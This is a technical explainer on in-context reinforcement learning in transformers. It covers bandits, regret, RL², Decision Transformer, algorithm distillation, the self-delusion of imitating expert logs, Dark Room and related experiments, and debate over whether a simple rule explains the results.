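# In-context reinforcement learning in transformers trained on learning histories

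## Reinforcement learning, transformers and learning without weight changes

A model does in-context reinforcement learning when it gets better at a task through trial, error and reward without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model receives a record of its own earlier attempts as input and does better on later ones. Work on the effect dates back to 2016, when two groups produced it in recurrent neural networks that they had trained to collect reward. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind produced it in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that they had trained only to predict the actions in logs of other learning programs. Their paper, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), also gave the effect its name.

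### Tasks, rewards and regret

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The environment then returns a number, the reward $r$, and moves to a new state. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to a reset. The usual formal model of a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the reward function and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Often the agent receives only a partial observation $o$ of the state, such as the view down one corridor of a maze.

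The aim is a policy with the highest expected return. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the return at step $t$ as the sum of the rewards still to come, each weighted by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that lies fifteen steps ahead counts for about 0.86.

An agent in an unfamiliar task can find out what its actions do only by acting. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the example of a doctor who sees how patients respond to the treatments prescribed but never how they would have responded to the others. Each decision can therefore exploit what the agent already has evidence for or explore an option whose value is uncertain, and time spent exploring can't be spent exploiting.

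The multi-armed bandit isolates this trade-off in a task with a single state and $k$ actions, or "arms", each of which gives rewards from its own unknown probability distribution. Three solutions from decades of theoretical work serve as benchmarks for learned agents. The upper confidence bound method (UCB) pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, which is its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the arm is pulled more. Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, draws one possible set of average rewards in proportion to its probability given the evidence, then pulls the arm that would be best if those averages were correct. The Gittins index assigns each arm a score from its own record, and pulling the highest-scoring arm is optimal for an agent that starts with the right prior beliefs and discounts future reward over an unlimited horizon.

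Regret measures how well such a method does. If $\mu^*$ is the expected reward of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm pulled at time $t$, the cumulative regret after $T$ pulls is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right).$$

In a bandit with two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, each pull of the worse arm reduces expected reward by 0.5. An agent that picks at random therefore loses about 25 over a hundred pulls, and its regret, the total expected reward lost, keeps growing at that rate. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) notes that when regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, the agent's average performance approaches that of the best policy.

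Tasks with many states also raise the problem of credit assignment, or working out which of many earlier actions led to a reward. In a small test environment called Key-to-Door, the agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and arrives in a room with a door. Reaching the door earns a reward only if the agent picked up the key at the start, and its actions in the empty room do not affect the reward.

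### Transformers and the prediction loss

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which in a language model stand for pieces of text and in a decision task can stand for observations, actions and rewards. Its central operation is self-attention. For each position $i$ the network computes three vectors, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and outputs a weighted average of the values:

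$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \operatorname{softmax}_j\big(\langle q_i, k_j\rangle\big)\, v_j .$$

The softmax function turns the match between the query and each key into positive weights that sum to one. A position can therefore give a large weight to one moment far back in the sequence, such as the step at which a reward arrived. The restriction $j \le i$ makes the transformer causal, meaning that no position has access to later ones, so the network can learn to predict the next item. The context window is the stretch of recent input that the model can use for a prediction. Lengthening it requires much more computation, which grows with the square of the sequence length.

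To train such a network on recorded behavior, one collects logs from $N$ tasks and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the recorded actions probable. Laskin and colleagues write the loss, a negative log-likelihood, as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big),$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the history of observations, actions and rewards up to the previous step. If the model gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.1 to the loss; at a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.3. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which the recorded agents took each action after each history. Rewards can appear in the history, as input, but the loss contains no term for them. A blunder in the log is as good a target as a winning move. The standard name for this kind of training is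 behavior cloning.

### Learning in the weights and learning in the context

Ordinary training is in-weights learning, in which an optimizer compares outputs with targets, or actions with rewards, and changes the weights $\theta$. During in-context learning, $\theta$ stays fixed, and the model's behavior changes because its input has changed, as when a language model learns a task from a few worked examples in its prompt.

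Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, define in-context reinforcement learning by testable behavior. The policy has the form $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t)$, where $C_t$ is the context and $\theta$ is constant at test time. The model must use the interaction history in $C_t$ to work out the structure of the task and choose better actions later. Merely responding to a prompt does not qualify, and neither does playing well from the first move, since that ability comes from earlier training and not from the context. The natural test is to draw a new task from the task distribution (the family of tasks used for training and testing), freeze the weights, start with an empty context and record the return of each successive episode. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "in-context improvement"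 for performance that rises as context accumulates.

Moeini and colleagues apply the term "in-context reinforcement learning" to the computation inside the network, on the hypothesis that the network runs some reinforcement learning algorithm each time it processes its context. They also mention a simpler possibility for the early systems, that the network identifies which of its training tasks the new one resembles and then acts as it would have acted there. Both would produce rising returns on familiar kinds of task. The behavioral definition is therefore the safer starting point, because it does not assume either explanation, and only experiments can determine which is correct.

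### Recurrent networks trained by reward

The 2016 systems were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward in a hidden state. In *RL²*, named for applying reinforcement learning to reinforcement learning, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave their network the current state, the previous action, the reward and a flag for the end of an episode. They grouped episodes into trials. Within a trial, the task stayed the same and the hidden state carried over from one episode to the next. Each new trial began with a new task and a blank hidden state. A conventional reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to maximize reward over the whole trial. Because exploration in an early episode can increase reward in later ones, this slow algorithm favors networks that learn fast in their hidden state.

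On bandits with five arms and a hundred pulls, the trained network collected an average total reward of 78.7, against 78.3 for the Gittins index, 78.0 for UCB, 74.7 for Thompson sampling and 49.9 for random play. With fifty arms and five hundred pulls, it collected 438.9, less than the Gittins index's 463.7. Duan and colleagues also trained a network to find a target in small simulated mazes from camera images, with two episodes per maze. Successful paths averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, though in some mazes the agent searched again in the second episode for a target it had already found. Paths did not get shorter when the researchers let it continue in the same maze for three more episodes (42.6, 43.5 and 43.9 steps), so the improvement stopped at about the number of episodes used in training.

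Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, independently developed nearly the same method and tested more closely what information the network used. They trained networks on 20,000 two-armed bandits, then set the learning rate to zero and tested them on new ones. The best of their networks had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, but higher regret than the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance, which shows that the improvement depended on reward and not on a fixed strategy that happened to suit bandits.

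A second experiment used eleven arms and only five pulls. One arm gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the last gave between 0.1 and 1, with the amount indicating which arm had the reward of 5. Pulling the informative arm first yields 0.55 on average, while guessing among the other ten yields 1.4. The trained network pulled the informative arm first and then the arm with the reward of 5 on every remaining pull. It gave up immediate reward for information, which standard UCB and Thompson sampling did not do here. The learned strategies were also specialized to their training tasks. Networks trained on pairs of arms whose reward rates always summed to one did well on such pairs but worse on pairs with unrelated rates.

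In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) treat RL² as the first landmark among meta-learners (systems that learn how to learn) that adapt through memory, and trace the development from RL² to DeepMind's large Adaptive Agent. In all of this work so far, reward drives both training and adaptation.

### Transformers that imitate recorded play

Another line of research dropped reward maximization from training. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained a transformer to predict actions from logs in which each step also carried the return-to-go, the total reward the recorded agent went on to collect in that episode. At test time the user sets a high target return, and the model produces the actions that tended to accompany such returns in the data. The Atari training data came from the experience that a DQN agent, a standard reinforcement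 learner, had gathered during its own training. The model was competitive with specialized methods for learning from fixed data.

Larger models followed. Lee, Nachum and colleagues trained one network on 41 Atari games (*Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, 2022). Reed, Żołna and colleagues trained Gato, a 1.2-billion-parameter transformer, on 604 tasks that included games, image captioning and stacking blocks with a robot arm (*A Generalist Agent*, 2022). Both models played many games well with a single set of weights, but neither got better at an unfamiliar task by practicing it. To adapt the models to new games or tasks, both groups fine-tuned them, that is, resumed training and changed the weights.

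Laskin and colleagues proposed that either the data contained no learning or the context was too short to show it. The details of the three systems fit this explanation. Lee and colleagues' data did contain learning, with play from every stage of DQN training, beginner to expert. But their model received only four frames at a time, or 156 tokens. A DQN agent improves over millions of steps, so its skill is practically constant across four frames, and the best prediction is that it will continue to play at its present level. Decision Transformer's window on Atari was 30 steps, or 50 for Pong, which is still a small part of one game. The extra steps did help, since with a window of a single step its score on Breakout dropped from 267.5 to 73.9, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra steps let the model identify which policy had produced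 the actions. That helps it imitate a player, which is different from surpassing one. On Key-to-Door, their context covered a whole episode, but the logs recorded random walks, so again there was no progress to imitate.

For Gato's training data, Reed and colleagues kept only episodes that scored at least 80 percent of the expert's return. This removed the weak early attempts, leaving hardly any examples of failure followed by improvement. The training sequences also left out rewards, so even a long record of attempts would not have shown directly which ones had succeeded. Reed and colleagues had hoped to adapt Gato to new tasks by placing demonstrations in the prompt, but its context window held only 1,024 tokens. They turned to fine-tuning because an informative demonstration would not fit in memory.

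Moeini and colleagues cite a proof that, without strong assumptions, a model with only one trajectory in its context cannot improve on the policies that generated its data. Laskin and colleagues tried to overcome this limitation with algorithm distillation, which trains a model on logs of entire learning processes and uses a context that spans several episodes.

It was not obvious that this would work. The training objective in RL² favors fast learning because fast learning raises the reward over a trial, but behavior cloning has no such pressure. An experiment by Duan and colleagues gave an early hint that imitation might still be enough. They suspected that their reinforcement learning algorithm was the weak point on the hardest bandits, so they trained the same recurrent network by supervised learning on recorded play of the Gittins index method. On new bandits, the network performed as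 well as that method. However, a bandit has only one state, and the Gittins rule is a fixed formula applied to a tally of payouts. Most reinforcement learning algorithms improve by changing a network's weights over thousands of episodes, and a log of their actions does not directly record those changes. It was still unclear whether training that only rewards correct prediction of such an algorithm's actions could produce a system that learns from reward.

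## How algorithm distillation trains a transformer

Laskin and colleagues argue that a log of observations, actions and rewards is enough to imitate a learner, because the learner's weights change only in response to experience. Random numbers aside, its next action therefore depends only on the history so far. On this view, a learning algorithm is a policy that takes in a history spanning many learning updates and returns a probability for each action. A transformer has the same kind of input and output, so in principle it can stand in for the source algorithm, the program whose training runs supply the logs.

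### From learning histories to a working model

The procedure starts with a family of tasks. In Dark Room, one of the environments that Laskin and colleagues used, the agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid for 20 steps per episode and observes only its own coordinates. One cell is the goal, and the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it is there. Each goal position is a separate task, and the observations don't reveal the goal. The researchers chose all their environments to hide the task in this way, because a model that could identify the task from its first observation would not need trial and error.

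For each training task, researchers train a fresh copy of the source algorithm until it plays well. In Dark Room, the source algorithm was A3C, a standard method that adjusts a network's weights to make rewarded actions more probable. The researchers save every step in order, from the first aimless episodes to the last efficient ones, and don't use the trained networks again. Each training run produces one learning history, for a total of 2,000 in Dark Room.

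The second stage trains a single transformer on all the histories. A full history is too long for the context window, so each training example is a stretch of consecutive steps that starts at a random point and covers several episodes. The loss is the behavior-cloning loss from above, $-\sum_t \log P_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t)$, but the history $h_{t-1}$ now extends back across several episodes. Each step takes three tokens, so a Dark Room episode takes 60 and four episodes take 240. Training also hides a random share of the input tokens, usually 30 percent, to keep the model from memorizing its data. For robots with continuous actions, *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025) replaces the log-probability with the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions.

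At deployment the weights are fixed, the task is new, and the context is empty, without any demonstrations. The model outputs probabilities for the first action, the software samples one, and the environment returns a reward and a new observation. The action, reward and observation go into the context, and the cycle repeats. Once the window is full, each new step pushes out the oldest one. Laskin and colleagues ran their models for 1,000 episodes (20,000 steps) in Dark Room, far more than the window holds. An early discovery can therefore have a lasting effect only through the better play it led to, which is still in the window after the discovery has dropped out.

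The loss has no reward term, and the user does not request a high score, whereas a Decision Transformer user does. Any tendency to collect reward therefore has to come from the behavior in the logs. If the source algorithm had been built to minimize reward, the same loss would train a model whose returns fall as its context fills. Some later versions add a target. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) gives its model a desired return and a remaining safety budget as extra inputs, but still trains it to predict logged actions by log-likelihood.

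### Why the best prediction is an improvement

Suppose the goal in Dark Room is in the top right corner and an A3C learner has just reached it by chance for the first time. The weight update makes the moves that led there slightly more probable, so in the next episode the learner moves up and to the right a little more often. A model that copies the move frequencies of the previous episodes will miss this shift. To predict it, the model has to use the location of the reward, because nothing else in the context indicates which way the behavior will change. In Laskin and colleagues' terms, accurate prediction requires the model to infer both the learner's current policy and the improved policy that comes next.

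Predicting the source learner's improvement lowers the loss only slightly, as a small example shows. Suppose each move is either right or wrong, and the learner's probability of a right move rises by one percentage point per episode. The context holds four episodes, at 60, 61, 62 and 63 percent, and the next episode will be at 64. A model that reproduces the average of its context gives the right move a probability of 0.615. One that continues the trend gives it 0.64, which lowers the expected loss by about 0.0013 per move. A model that ignored the context and always output 0.5 would have an expected loss about 0.040 per move higher than the model that continues the trend. Estimating the learner's current skill therefore lowers the loss roughly thirty times as much as predicting its next improvement, and a model could fit the logs quite well without predicting improvement.

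If the model does pick up the trend, its own play during deployment enters the context and shapes its next predictions. After it plays at 64 percent, the most accurate continuation of that history is an episode at 65 percent. The model can improve this way without having a goal of getting better, because it outputs what a learner with this record would do next, and that learner would do slightly better than before.

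### Why expert logs fail

Recordings of experts show better play than recordings of beginners, but they can leave out the exploration needed to discover which actions are good. Consider a two-armed bandit with two equally likely tasks. In the first, arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and arm B with probability 0.2; in the second, the probabilities are reversed. The expert knows which task it faces and always pulls the better arm, so each log contains only pulls of A or only pulls of B.

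A model trained on these logs has no basis for its first choice, so it picks each arm half the time. Suppose it picks A. In the training data, a first pull of A occurred only in the first task, and another A always followed. The model therefore keeps pulling A with probability 1, however often A gives no reward. The arm it picks first is the better one in half of all runs, so its average reward per pull is 0.8 in those runs and 0.2 in the rest. Its overall average is 0.5, the same as random play, even though it imitates a perfect expert and predicts that expert's actions as well as possible without being told the task.

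The training data could instead come from a crude learner that does not know which arm is better. It starts with a random arm, repeats an arm that has just paid and switches after a miss. A model that imitates it exactly will leave arm A as soon as A fails. From the second pull on, the model picks the better arm 80 percent of the time and earns 0.68 per pull ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$). A learner that kept count of the payouts would do better and approach 0.8. This model and the one trained on the expert have the same training losses, 0.69 on the first pull, where the choice of arm is a coin toss, and zero on every later one.

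Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the error in the first case a self-delusion: the model takes its own action as evidence about the world. They trace it to one factor in Bayes' rule. Let $\theta$ here stand for the hidden task, $a$ for an action and $o$ for its outcome. Someone who watches the expert should update by

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

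The middle factor, $P(a \mid \theta)$, is there because the expert chose the action with the task in view, so the choice carries information. When the model itself has chosen the action without that information, the factor should go:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ comes from the theory of causation and marks an action as an intervention. A network trained only to predict expert logs learns the first formula but needs the second when it acts. In the two-armed bandit, $P(a \mid \theta)$ is 1 for one task and 0 for the other, so under the first formula a single action rules out one task, and no number of payouts can change that.

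Ortega and colleagues simulated both formulas on a bandit with five arms, where the best arm gave a reward 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The noisy expert pulled the best arm on 60 percent of rounds. When the imitator counted its own actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three sample runs. In one of those two, it pulled the same arm on nineteen of twenty rounds, though that arm rewarded it only five times. When it treated its actions as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

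As that simulation suggests, the problem remains even when the expert makes some mistakes. If the expert in the two-armed bandit errs on one pull in ten, the imitator treats a single pull of A as nine-to-one evidence for the first task, while a miss is only four-to-one evidence against it. After a pull of A that misses, the imitator therefore still favors the first task by 2.25 to one, although the miss alone should have made the second task four times as likely. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) varied the noise in both the expert and the rewards in the five-armed bandit, and found that imitation suffers when the rewards are noisier than the expert. Where outcomes reveal the task clearly, they can outweigh the false evidence from the model's own actions.

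More data does not help, because the model already predicts the data correctly. Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to let the model act during training while an expert indicates the action the expert would have taken at each step. A fixed set of logs can't provide such an expert. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions also removes the delusion, but this requires new interaction with the environment. They describe the same error in language models. When it is unclear who wrote a research paper, a model might output "Maxwell" and then treat that name as evidence that Maxwell is the author when it predicts the rest of the text.

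Algorithm distillation avoids the problem by recording a different kind of agent. A learner that starts without the answer chooses its actions from the history alone. Given the same history, it would act the same way in either task, so the factor for its action is equal for both and cancels. The derivation in Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, makes this precise. They show that the model with the lowest possible loss satisfies

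$$P_{\theta^*}(a_t \mid x_t) = \sum_{M} P(M \mid x_t)\, P_{\text{source}}(a_t \mid x_t, M),$$

where $\theta^*$ are the weights of that model, $x_t$ is the history with the current observation, and $M$ runs over the training tasks. The prediction is thus an average of what the source would do in each task, weighted by how probable the task is given the history. For an expert, the last term differs from task to task, and the weights contain the false evidence. For a learner with no outside information, the last term is the same for every $M$. The weights sum to one and drop out, and what remains is the source algorithm itself.

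Laskin and colleagues explain the failure of expert distillation (the same training on logs of skilled agents) differently. A model on a new task has to explore first, but expert logs contain no exploration, so the model enters situations unlike any in its training data. A LessWrong post, *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper*, adds that expert episodes in such environments always end in reward, so a model trained on them never learns what to do when no reward comes. Both explanations fit Dark Room, where the goal never moves and an expert always reaches it. Neither is needed to explain the failure in the two-armed bandit, where the expert's logs contain many misses and self-delusion alone is enough to make the imitator fail.

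The recorded agent need not be a reinforcement learning algorithm, but it matters where its information comes from. Kwon and colleagues use a teacher program made of hand-written rules and pretrained controllers. It searches until the first reward or cost reveals the hidden task, then switches to skilled play. They withhold the goal and the hazards from the teacher so that it acts only on inputs that the model will also have.

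With real learning histories, the cancellation is only approximate. A training stretch that begins halfway through a history shows a learner whose weights already reflect hundreds of earlier episodes. The learner may head straight for the goal before any reward has appeared in the stretch, and to that extent its moves reveal the task just as an expert's do. The A3C logs also lack information, because Laskin and colleagues ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel, all updating shared weights, but saved each copy's log separately. A single log therefore leaves out most of the experience behind the progress it records. The damage is limited because a half-trained learner plays erratically, which makes its actions weaker evidence of the task than an expert's, and because its logs still include failures followed by changes in behavior.

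### Skipping episodes to learn faster

A faithful copy of the source algorithm would also learn as slowly as the source. Algorithms such as A3C change their weights in small steps. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, point out that such algorithms can need several updates to learn from a discovery and repeat poor actions in the meantime. A model distilled from one of them inherits both the delay and the repeated mistakes.

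Laskin and colleagues deleted most of the source algorithm's training log, and the model trained on what remained learned faster than the source. In one experiment, they trained A3C on 2,048 tasks for 2,000 episodes each, with a single agent per task, and kept every tenth episode, which left 200 episodes in each history. Suppose the source gains one point of skill per episode, so it needs 100 episodes to go from 0 to 100. The shortened log contains its episodes at skill 0, 10, 20 and so on, each ten points better than the last. If a model trained on this log reproduces that pattern on a new task, it gets from 0 to 100 in ten episodes.

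Skipping episodes also makes the progress easier to detect. In the earlier calculation, the share of right moves rose from 60 to 63 percent over four consecutive episodes, and predicting the rise to 64 instead of copying the average reduced the loss by 0.0013 per move. With every tenth episode, the context shows 24, 34, 44 and 54 percent before the same 64, and predicting the rise reduces the loss by about 0.127 per move, nearly a hundred times as much. The same window also covers ten times as much of the source's training, which matters when the window's length is the main constraint.

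The tenfold gain is an idealization, because real learning curves are not straight lines and skipping episodes on a flat stretch gains nothing. More importantly, the source had ten episodes of evidence for each ten-point step, while the model has only one. This works if the source was slow to use what it had already found, but fails if the deleted episodes contained the discovery itself. Suppose the source first reached the goal in episode 14, and the log keeps only episodes 11 and 21. In episode 21, the source heads for a place that nothing in the context has shown to be rewarding. As with expert logs, the model can only guess the direction, and its first moves then look like evidence that the guess was correct.

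A Dark Room episode has 20 steps and the grid has 80 cells besides the starting one, so checking every cell takes at least four episodes, however the training data is prepared. Beaussant and Mounsif therefore tune the number of episodes to skip for each environment. They say that keeping too few episodes makes in-context learning unstable, while keeping too many increases the computation needed for training and can slow the model's learning.

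## What the first experiments found, and whether a simple rule explains them

Laskin and colleagues tested algorithm distillation on a bandit, several dark grid rooms and a three-dimensional maze. In each, the distilled transformer collected more reward as its context filled with its own attempts. The kind of learning involved is less clear, because every task except the bandit amounts to finding hidden places and returning to them.

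### A bandit whose good arms switch

The bandit had ten arms and allowed 100 pulls. The source algorithm was UCB. In training, the reward lay under odd-numbered arms 95 percent of the time; at test, it lay under even-numbered arms 95 percent of the time. Laskin and colleagues scored every model on a scale where random play gets 0 and UCB gets 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{r - r_{\text{random}}}{r_{\text{UCB}} - r_{\text{random}}}.$$

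On bandits with the training proportions, the distilled transformer and RL² both learned reliably. Expert distillation beat random guessing but did poorly compared with the other two. After the switch, the distilled transformer still performed nearly as well as UCB, while RL² and expert distillation failed to learn the tasks.

RL² probably failed because it had learned to favor odd arms. It is trained to maximize reward, and when rewards fall on odd arms in nineteen of twenty bandits, a network gets more reward by trying those arms first and giving up early on the others. Wang and colleagues' networks had specialized to their training bandits in much the same way. UCB ignores the arms' numbers and chooses using only each arm's record, so a transformer that copies it closely has no preference for odd arms that the switch could turn into a disadvantage.

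The switch changed only how often each kind of bandit came up, so it is milder than it sounds. About one in twenty training bandits already rewarded an even arm, so the transformer had seen examples of every kind of bandit it met at test, though far fewer of some kinds.

### Hidden goals in dark rooms and a water maze

The basic Dark Room is the 9-by-9 grid described earlier, with 20 steps per episode and a reward of 1 for every step at the goal. The hard version is a 17-by-17 grid, and the agent gets the reward only once per episode. Even an agent that entered a new cell on each of its 20 steps would need fifteen episodes to check all 288 cells other than its starting cell.

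Dark Key-to-Door uses the 9-by-9 room again. The agent earns a reward of 1 for stepping on an invisible key and another 1 for then reaching an invisible door. Episodes last 50 steps and start from a random cell, whereas the other environments have a fixed start. With 81 possible places for the key and 81 for the door, there are $81^2 = 6{,}561$ tasks.

Watermaze is a simulated version of a classic test of spatial memory, in which an animal swims in a pool until it finds a hidden platform. The agent sees small first-person color images and has eight actions, including turns. It starts each 50-step episode at the center of the pool, and patterns on the walls can help it remember where the platform was. The platform can be anywhere in the pool, so the number of tasks is unlimited.

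Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories from A3C for each of the dark environments, and 4,000 for Watermaze from a version of DQN that ran 16 copies of the agent in parallel. The transformer was tiny by current standards, with four layers containing about 1.1 million weights. They tested it for 1,000 episodes per task in the dark environments and 160 in Watermaze, and averaged each learning curve over 100 runs (20 test runs for each of five separately trained models).

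The distilled transformer's returns rose with experience in all four environments. Laskin and colleagues used RL², trained for a billion steps in the environment, as an approximate upper limit. The transformer matched RL²'s final performance in both versions of Dark Room and came within 13 percent of it in Watermaze, though it had learned only from logs. Expert distillation stayed flat or got worse in these three environments. It improved slightly in Key-to-Door, where the agent's random starting position is sometimes beside the key, which makes the first half of the task easy.

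### How much faster than the source

The distilled transformer also needed far fewer steps than the source algorithm to reach a good policy, and much of this gain comes from how the source algorithms gathered experience. In the dark rooms, A3C's 100 parallel copies of the agent learned together, so for every step in one copy's log, the source took about 100 steps in total. A transformer that only reproduced one log's progress at the same pace would therefore appear up to 100 times as efficient as the source. Laskin and colleagues describe the gain as a byproduct of turning a parallel algorithm into a single stream.

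In one experiment, the source algorithm ran one agent per task and the researchers kept every tenth episode. The transformer still learned new Key-to-Door tasks much faster than A3C, and parallel agents do not explain that result. But A3C began each task with a blank network, while the transformer had already trained on logs from 2,048 tasks. At 2,000 episodes per task and 50 steps per episode, those logs recorded about 205 million steps before the researchers thinned them out. From this data the transformer could learn the size of the room, what each move does and that the key comes before the door. For this reason, a commenter on LessWrong asked whether the learning curves were a fair comparison. The comparison does show that the transformer can adapt to another task with little new experience after training on about two thousand others.

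The source algorithm's final performance was slightly higher than the transformer's, but it used a separate set of weights for each task, while the transformer used one set for all tasks.

### What the effect depends on

Laskin and colleagues then varied the length of the context. Models needed two to four episodes of context to learn a nearly optimal policy. Improvement first appeared at about one episode, probably because a window of that length still holds most of the previous attempt when a new one begins. With a much shorter window, the previous attempt drops out of the context soon after a new one begins, along with any record of where its reward came from. The paper identifies the environment for this experiment as Dark Room in the text but as Dark Key-to-Door in the figure's caption.

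This dependence limits where the method can work. The researchers left out Atari because its episodes can run to thousands of steps, so several won't fit in an ordinary transformer's window. They name long episodes as the method's main limitation. In *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024) similarly criticize earlier in-context methods in general for needing whole episodes in the context, since complex environments tend to have long episodes and few rewards.

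The number of training tasks mattered just as much. In Key-to-Door, models trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks showed no in-context learning on new ones. Models trained on 37, 75 or 151 tasks improved somewhat over 300 episodes but never became good. The best models had trained on 1,212 or 2,424 tasks, about 18 and 37 percent of the total. A model trained on a few tasks can predict its logs by memorizing where the keys and doors are, which doesn't help in a new task. With a thousand or more tasks, it is easier to predict the logs by using the rewards in the context.

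Other changes had smaller effects. In-context learning appeared at every model size tested, and deeper and wider models did better. A recurrent network trained on the same histories also learned in context but consistently did worse than the transformer, so self-attention helps but isn't essential. In an environment with 50-step episodes and a window of four episodes, attention maps show that the transformer uses several past episodes to choose its next action. Any method that uses earlier rewards, crude or sophisticated, would produce such maps.

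In the hard version of Dark Room, Laskin and colleagues got better results with label smoothing. The training target normally gives the recorded action a probability of 1, and label smoothing spreads part of that probability evenly over all actions. With their setting and five actions, the target becomes 0.84 for the recorded action and 0.04 for each of the others. A model that fits these targets perfectly acts like the source 80% of the time and picks an action at random the other 20%. Some of its exploration in this room may therefore come from noise the researchers added, in addition to whatever it learned from A3C.

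In a last experiment, the researchers put stretches of A3C's learning histories on held-out Dark Room tasks into the context before the model's first move. These stretches ranged from nearly random to nearly expert play. The distilled transformer improved on every one of these starting policies until it was nearly optimal, and it got there sooner when the starting policy was better. The expert-distilled model improved slightly at first and then stayed at about the level of the play in its context.

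### The case for a simple rule

Some readers took these results as a sign that the transformer had learned a general reinforcement learning algorithm. In a LessWrong post on the paper, a critic says that a much simpler rule would be enough, at least in Dark Room. Under this rule, if the context contains an episode that ended in reward, the agent goes to the place where it ended. Otherwise, it moves more or less at random. The room's 81 tasks differ only in which cell holds the reward, and the critic thinks they count as different tasks only if "task" is defined unusually narrowly.

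The rule would do very well. From the center of a 9-by-9 room, a goal is on average

$$2 \times \frac{4+3+2+1+0+1+2+3+4}{9} = \frac{40}{9} \approx 4.4$$

steps away, since the columns and the rows each contribute 20/9. An agent that knows the goal, walks straight there and stays put collects a reward on the remaining 15.6 of its 20 steps, or on one more if the move that lands on the goal also pays. Nothing can beat this, because no route is shorter. However clever a learner is, its final score in Dark Room can't exceed the rule's, so a high final score says nothing about which of the two the transformer has learned.

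Random wandering would also find most goals fairly soon. In 20 steps, a random walk with Dark Room's five actions visits roughly ten cells besides the starting one, about an eighth of the room. Finding a typical goal this way would take about ten episodes, though finding one in a corner would take much longer.

Training on learning histories could well produce such a rule. The source algorithm ran until it had mastered each task, so in many training examples the learner already reaches the goal in every episode, and the rule predicts almost all of its moves. The rule also fits the ideal distilled model that Ma and colleagues derived, which infers the task and then acts as the source algorithm would. In Dark Room, a single reward is enough to identify the task because only one cell gives reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can make much harder inferences.

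The critic can also explain why expert distillation fails. A model trained only on successful episodes would pick some goal from its training data and keep walking there, whether or not it got a reward. Its returns would stay flat except when the true goal happened to lie on the way. The self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues analyzed leads to the same behavior, so we can't use the failure of expert distillation to tell whether the simple rule or a general learner is the right explanation.

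Other readers questioned how much it matters whether a simple rule explains the results. One replied that the more important question is how well transformers can do reinforcement learning in context after being trained for it, and that a rule might explain these results even if the model had also distilled some of an algorithm. Another was not surprised by the result, because models trained to imitate agents can imitate many kinds of behavior, and a rough copy of a learning algorithm seems within their ability. The critic agreed that the experiments had come out as expected but doubted that the approach had much potential. In a large environment with randomness, an agent needs many observations to estimate the effects of its actions, and the earliest ones keep dropping out of the context window. Asked again after context windows had grown, the critic still expected abilities learned in context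 to be negligible compared with those learned in training.

### How well the rule fits the other results

The bandit result is the hardest to explain with the simple rule. On a bandit, the rule is "repeat an arm that has just paid, otherwise try another", which does badly when payouts are noisy. Suppose one arm pays with probability 0.8 and the other nine with probability 0.2. An agent that follows the rule leaves the good arm after one in five pulls and then has to find it again. In the long run it pulls the good arm only 31 percent of the time and earns 0.38 per pull, compared with 0.26 for random play and 0.8 for always pulling the good arm. Laskin and colleagues do not state the payout probabilities in their description, but they call the bandit similar to the one in *RL²*, where payouts were noisy. To come close to UCB on such a bandit, the transformer must have used each arm's whole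 record instead of only the last payout.

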